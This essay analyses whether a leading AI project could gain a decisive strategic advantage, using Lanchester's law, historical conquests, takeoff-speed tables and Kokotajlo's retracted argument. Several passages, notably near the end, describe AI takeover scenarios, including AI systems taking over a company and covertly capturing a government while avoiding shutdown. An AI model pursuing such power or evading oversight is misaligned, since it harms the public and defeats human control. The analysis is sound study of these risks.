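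A leading AI company's revenue today is small compared with world output or military spending. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, meaning current sales extended over a full year, at more than $65 billion in August 2026. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and the world's militaries spent about $2.7 trillion in 2024.

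| Annual budget or revenue | Gain needed to match world military spending | Gain needed to match world output |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, 2014 | 1,800-fold | 80,000-fold |
| $65 billion, 2026 | about 42-fold | about 1,800-fold |

AI companies have therefore covered much of Christiano's distance just by growing. If diegocaleiro is right that military power is what matters, the remaining factor is 42. But matching a year of military spending wouldn't give a company the weapons, bases and trained soldiers that states have accumulated over decades. A company that kept its best AI to itself to get ahead would also lose customers, and with them much of its revenue.

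If the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year, as in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, a seven-month lead in methods gives a 1.9-fold advantage. A 42-fold advantage would require a lead of 3.4 years, and an 1,800-fold advantage almost seven years. A far more generous assumption is to count the eightfold yearly rise in task length as an eightfold rise in productivity. The required leads are then 1.8 and 3.6 years, and at the current pace every measured lead is still much too short.

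### Better fighters against more of them

Christiano estimates an actor's strength by multiplying its size by its productivity. In a fight, size can matter more than this formula implies, for reasons that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War.

Suppose two forces have A and B fighters, and everyone can shoot at anyone on the other side. Each of A's fighters disables *a* enemies a day, and each of B's disables *b*. Then:

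dB/dt = −aA

dA/dt = −bB

While the fight lasts, the quantity aA² − bB² doesn't change. If it is positive, A still has fighters left when B has none. Each side's strength is therefore the quality of its fighters multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force shoots more and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

A force outnumbered 10 to 1 needs fighters 100 times as good as the enemy's to break even. If its 100 fighters are 50 times as good as their 1,000 opponents, it loses all of them and 707 opponents survive. If they are 200 times as good, it wins with 71 left.

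The smaller force needs less of an advantage in quality if the enemy doesn't fight all at once. If the 1,000 arrive in ten groups of 100, each after the previous group has lost, the smaller force has to beat 10 × 100² rather than 1,000², so its fighters need to be only 10 times as good. A factor of 10 is also enough where a narrow passage lets only equal numbers fight at any moment, because strength then depends on quality times the number of fighters rather than that number squared.

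AI agents can be copied, so a follower might try to make up for lower quality with numbers. By AISI's figures, a full-length attempt at its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one Claude attempt would pay for about 71 DeepSeek attempts. But DeepSeek's model didn't get as far on the 32-step network, and all 71 attempts may stall at the same obstacle. Lanchester's equations wouldn't apply in that case, because they assume that every fighter can do at least some damage.

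### Cortés, Pizarro and the Gulf War

Joshua Fox, another member of the reading group, offered the Spanish conquests in America as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Twice, a few hundred men brought down a large empire, so he did not think it was luck.

Lanchester's law makes it very hard to believe that better weapons alone explain the Spanish conquest of the Inca empire. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro had 168 men at Cajamarca in Peru, and the Inca ruler Atahualpa had an army of perhaps 40,000 nearby. Outnumbered 238 to 1, each Spaniard would have had to be worth about 57,000 Incas (238 squared) in an open battle. Steel and horses were a great advantage, but not on that scale. Pizarro avoided an open battle by inviting Atahualpa into the town square, attacking his mostly unarmed attendants and taking him hostage. The empire had also just been through a civil war, and peoples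 the Incas had conquered joined the Spaniards.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of his men. When he took the city a year later he still had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards, but tens of thousands of local allies fought with them, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had also killed many of the defenders. His allies meant he was no longer heavily outnumbered, so by Lanchester's law he could win without an enormous advantage in quality.

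Commenters on KatjaGrace's post disputed Fox's example by pointing to the conquerors' allies and to disease. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI, replied that an AI trying to take over would also have human help, and that it might advise one side in a war between states and end up in charge afterward. This is a good answer to the claim that the allies make the conquests irrelevant. But it also means that the conquerors' success depended on divisions among their opponents, and a lead in AI doesn't guarantee that an AI would find such divisions or be able to exploit them.

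In the 1991 Gulf War, better equipment mattered much more. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours of ground fighting, after more than five weeks of bombing. The coalition lost fewer than 400 people, while Iraq lost at least several thousand and perhaps tens of thousands. In one engagement, nine American tanks and some lighter vehicles destroyed 28 Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes without losing any. Counting only tanks, the Americans needed each of theirs to be about ten times as good as an Iraqi one to break even under Lanchester's law. They did far better because their sights worked in a sandstorm that left the Iraqi crews hardly able to see them.

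In the equations, the Iraqi tanks' *b* had fallen almost to zero. When one side can't hit back, its numbers stop mattering. A modest technical improvement can have this effect if it defeats the other side's only means of fighting. A general lead on benchmarks is little evidence that an AI has found such a weakness.

The war is poor evidence of what a small group could do, though. The coalition had at least as many troops in the region as Iraq and about five months to assemble them. It also had a limited aim, and Iraq's government stayed in power for another twelve years.

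### When a few months might be enough

The comparison between leads and 42-fold gains assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace. Bostrom's case for a decisive lead depends on a much faster *takeoff*, his term for AI's rise from about human level to far above it. In KatjaGrace's summary of the argument, leading projects in past technological races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project completes its takeoff before the next one starts its own.

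Even if the two takeoffs overlap, the second AI may be far behind when the first reaches superintelligence, because progress speeds up during a takeoff. To see how the gap depends on the takeoff's length, suppose a takeoff raises an AI's productivity 1,000-fold at a steady rate, and the leader starts four months before its rival.

| Length of the takeoff | Leader's advantage when it finishes |
|---|---|
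| 1 month | 1,000× (the rival hasn't started) |
| 6 months | 100× |
| 2 years | 3.2× |
| 10 years | 1.3× |

With a four-month lead, the advantage would reach 42-fold only if the takeoff took about seven months or less. If progress accelerated during the takeoff, as Bostrom expected, the advantage in the middle rows would be larger. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would probably produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. He disagreed with Bostrom mostly about how likely such changes are.

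The table also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom thought that even a project able to closely monitor the leader would need months to change its approach. A member of the reading group doubted this, since anyone who had the leader's code could run it. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was losing, and that the code might suit only the leader's machines.

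*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on possible routes to world domination, argues that a fast takeoff is less likely with present methods than it seemed when Bostrom wrote. It explains that some earlier writers imagined an AI built mainly from explicit programming, which could rewrite itself in hours. Today's models need lengthy training, so the essay predicts that the transition to superintelligence will take months to years, with several projects going through it at the same time.

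### Kokotajlo's argument, and his mistake

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might get far enough ahead even in a soft takeoff. He assumed, following Christiano, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster.

He began with war, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. For instance, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Germany in 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. He admitted that he was no historian. The comparison is doubtful because an army sent back in time would soon run short of fuel and spare parts that only its own period could supply.

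If a 30-year lead was once enough and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months to 3 years should have the same effect. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology, and that a company could keep its discoveries to itself better than a country could. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial machinery from spreading, but an AI project involves far fewer people and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

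Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 important ideas a year. A 30-year lead is then 3,000 ideas, and a project that is 3 years ahead has 300 that nobody else knows. If progress becomes ten times faster, the world produces 1,000 ideas a year. A lead of 3,000 ideas now takes only 3 years to make up, as Kokotajlo had said. But the project's 300 ideas now put it less than four months ahead. To stay 3 years ahead, it would need 3,000 ideas that nobody else knows.

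He compared two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. As in Davidson's equation, the distance between them grows but the lead in time stays the same. If 90 percent of a project's new ideas are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in time shrinks greatly. A four-month lead today would fall to about 12 days if public research made all progress ten times faster and the leader's private hoard stayed the same.

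The evidence so far fits this only partly. Epoch AI finds that frontier capabilities have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and the time a model spends in first place has fallen from a year to seven weeks, though more companies now compete for the lead. Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier has not shrunk. It averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026.

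A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to win would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, but the correction still holds, because his original claim required a 3,000-idea lead in the example and the project has only 300.

He did not rule out a decisive lead. He thought a single corporation would probably gain one if it did 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do it.

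### How rivals might respond

A leader's rivals could combine their efforts. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult in AI research, because he thought progress came mostly from a few exceptional people talking face to face. He also noted that a successful coalition could itself be the project that wins. Rivals could also refuse to supply computing power to a leader they feared. Anthropic, for example, rents most of its computing power from companies that develop competing models.

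Lanchester's law gives an idea of how much rivals might gain by acting together. If each unit of compute were a fighter, and OpenAI faced the other four American developers in the earlier table of compute in use, its units would have to be 6.4 times as effective as theirs if the four acted together. If OpenAI could take them on one after another, 1.75 times would be enough. Companies don't fight like this, so the numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a leader would want to keep its rivals apart.

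Governments might take over the leading project. Bostrom expected states that foresaw an intelligence explosion to monitor AI projects and perhaps seize control of them. A large project would be hard to hide, though a small one designed to be secret from the start might escape notice. An international agreement is another possibility, but the nearest precedent failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put nuclear technology under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused.

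A country that expected to lose could also attack the leader's AI programme before it was too late. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports this as the main argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which holds that states that believe a decisive advantage is possible have strong reasons to sabotage the leader through cyberattacks or even bombing, and that today's AI projects are quite vulnerable to both. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post about a forecasting scenario, compares this with a country that learns its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year and can either surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the programme. The leader, in turn, has an incentive to use its advantage before the rival catches up.

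The United States was in that position from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war, but no president started one. Fox thought the country could have dominated the world if it had used its bombs without moral constraint. Another commenter doubted it, because the first bombs could have destroyed only a few cities, and the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group inside the project would have found it much harder to take control.

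Today a leader would also have to deal with nuclear retaliation. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an advantage isn't decisive unless it removes at least one of the conditions for deterrence. The leader could do this by destroying the rival's weapons before they were used, preventing the rival's government from ordering a strike, or protecting itself so well that a strike no longer mattered. Missile defences and shelters for a whole population would take years to build, much longer than any lead measured so far. Finding every submarine might depend more on software, but it would still require sensors at sea.

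Kokotajlo imagined a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, rather than by fighting it. The company would have the help of advanced AI, and its own AI systems would already have taken it over. This would require neither a 42-fold gain in productivity nor a way to stop nuclear missiles. The attempt would have to stay hidden, however, because a government that discovered it in time could shut the company down.
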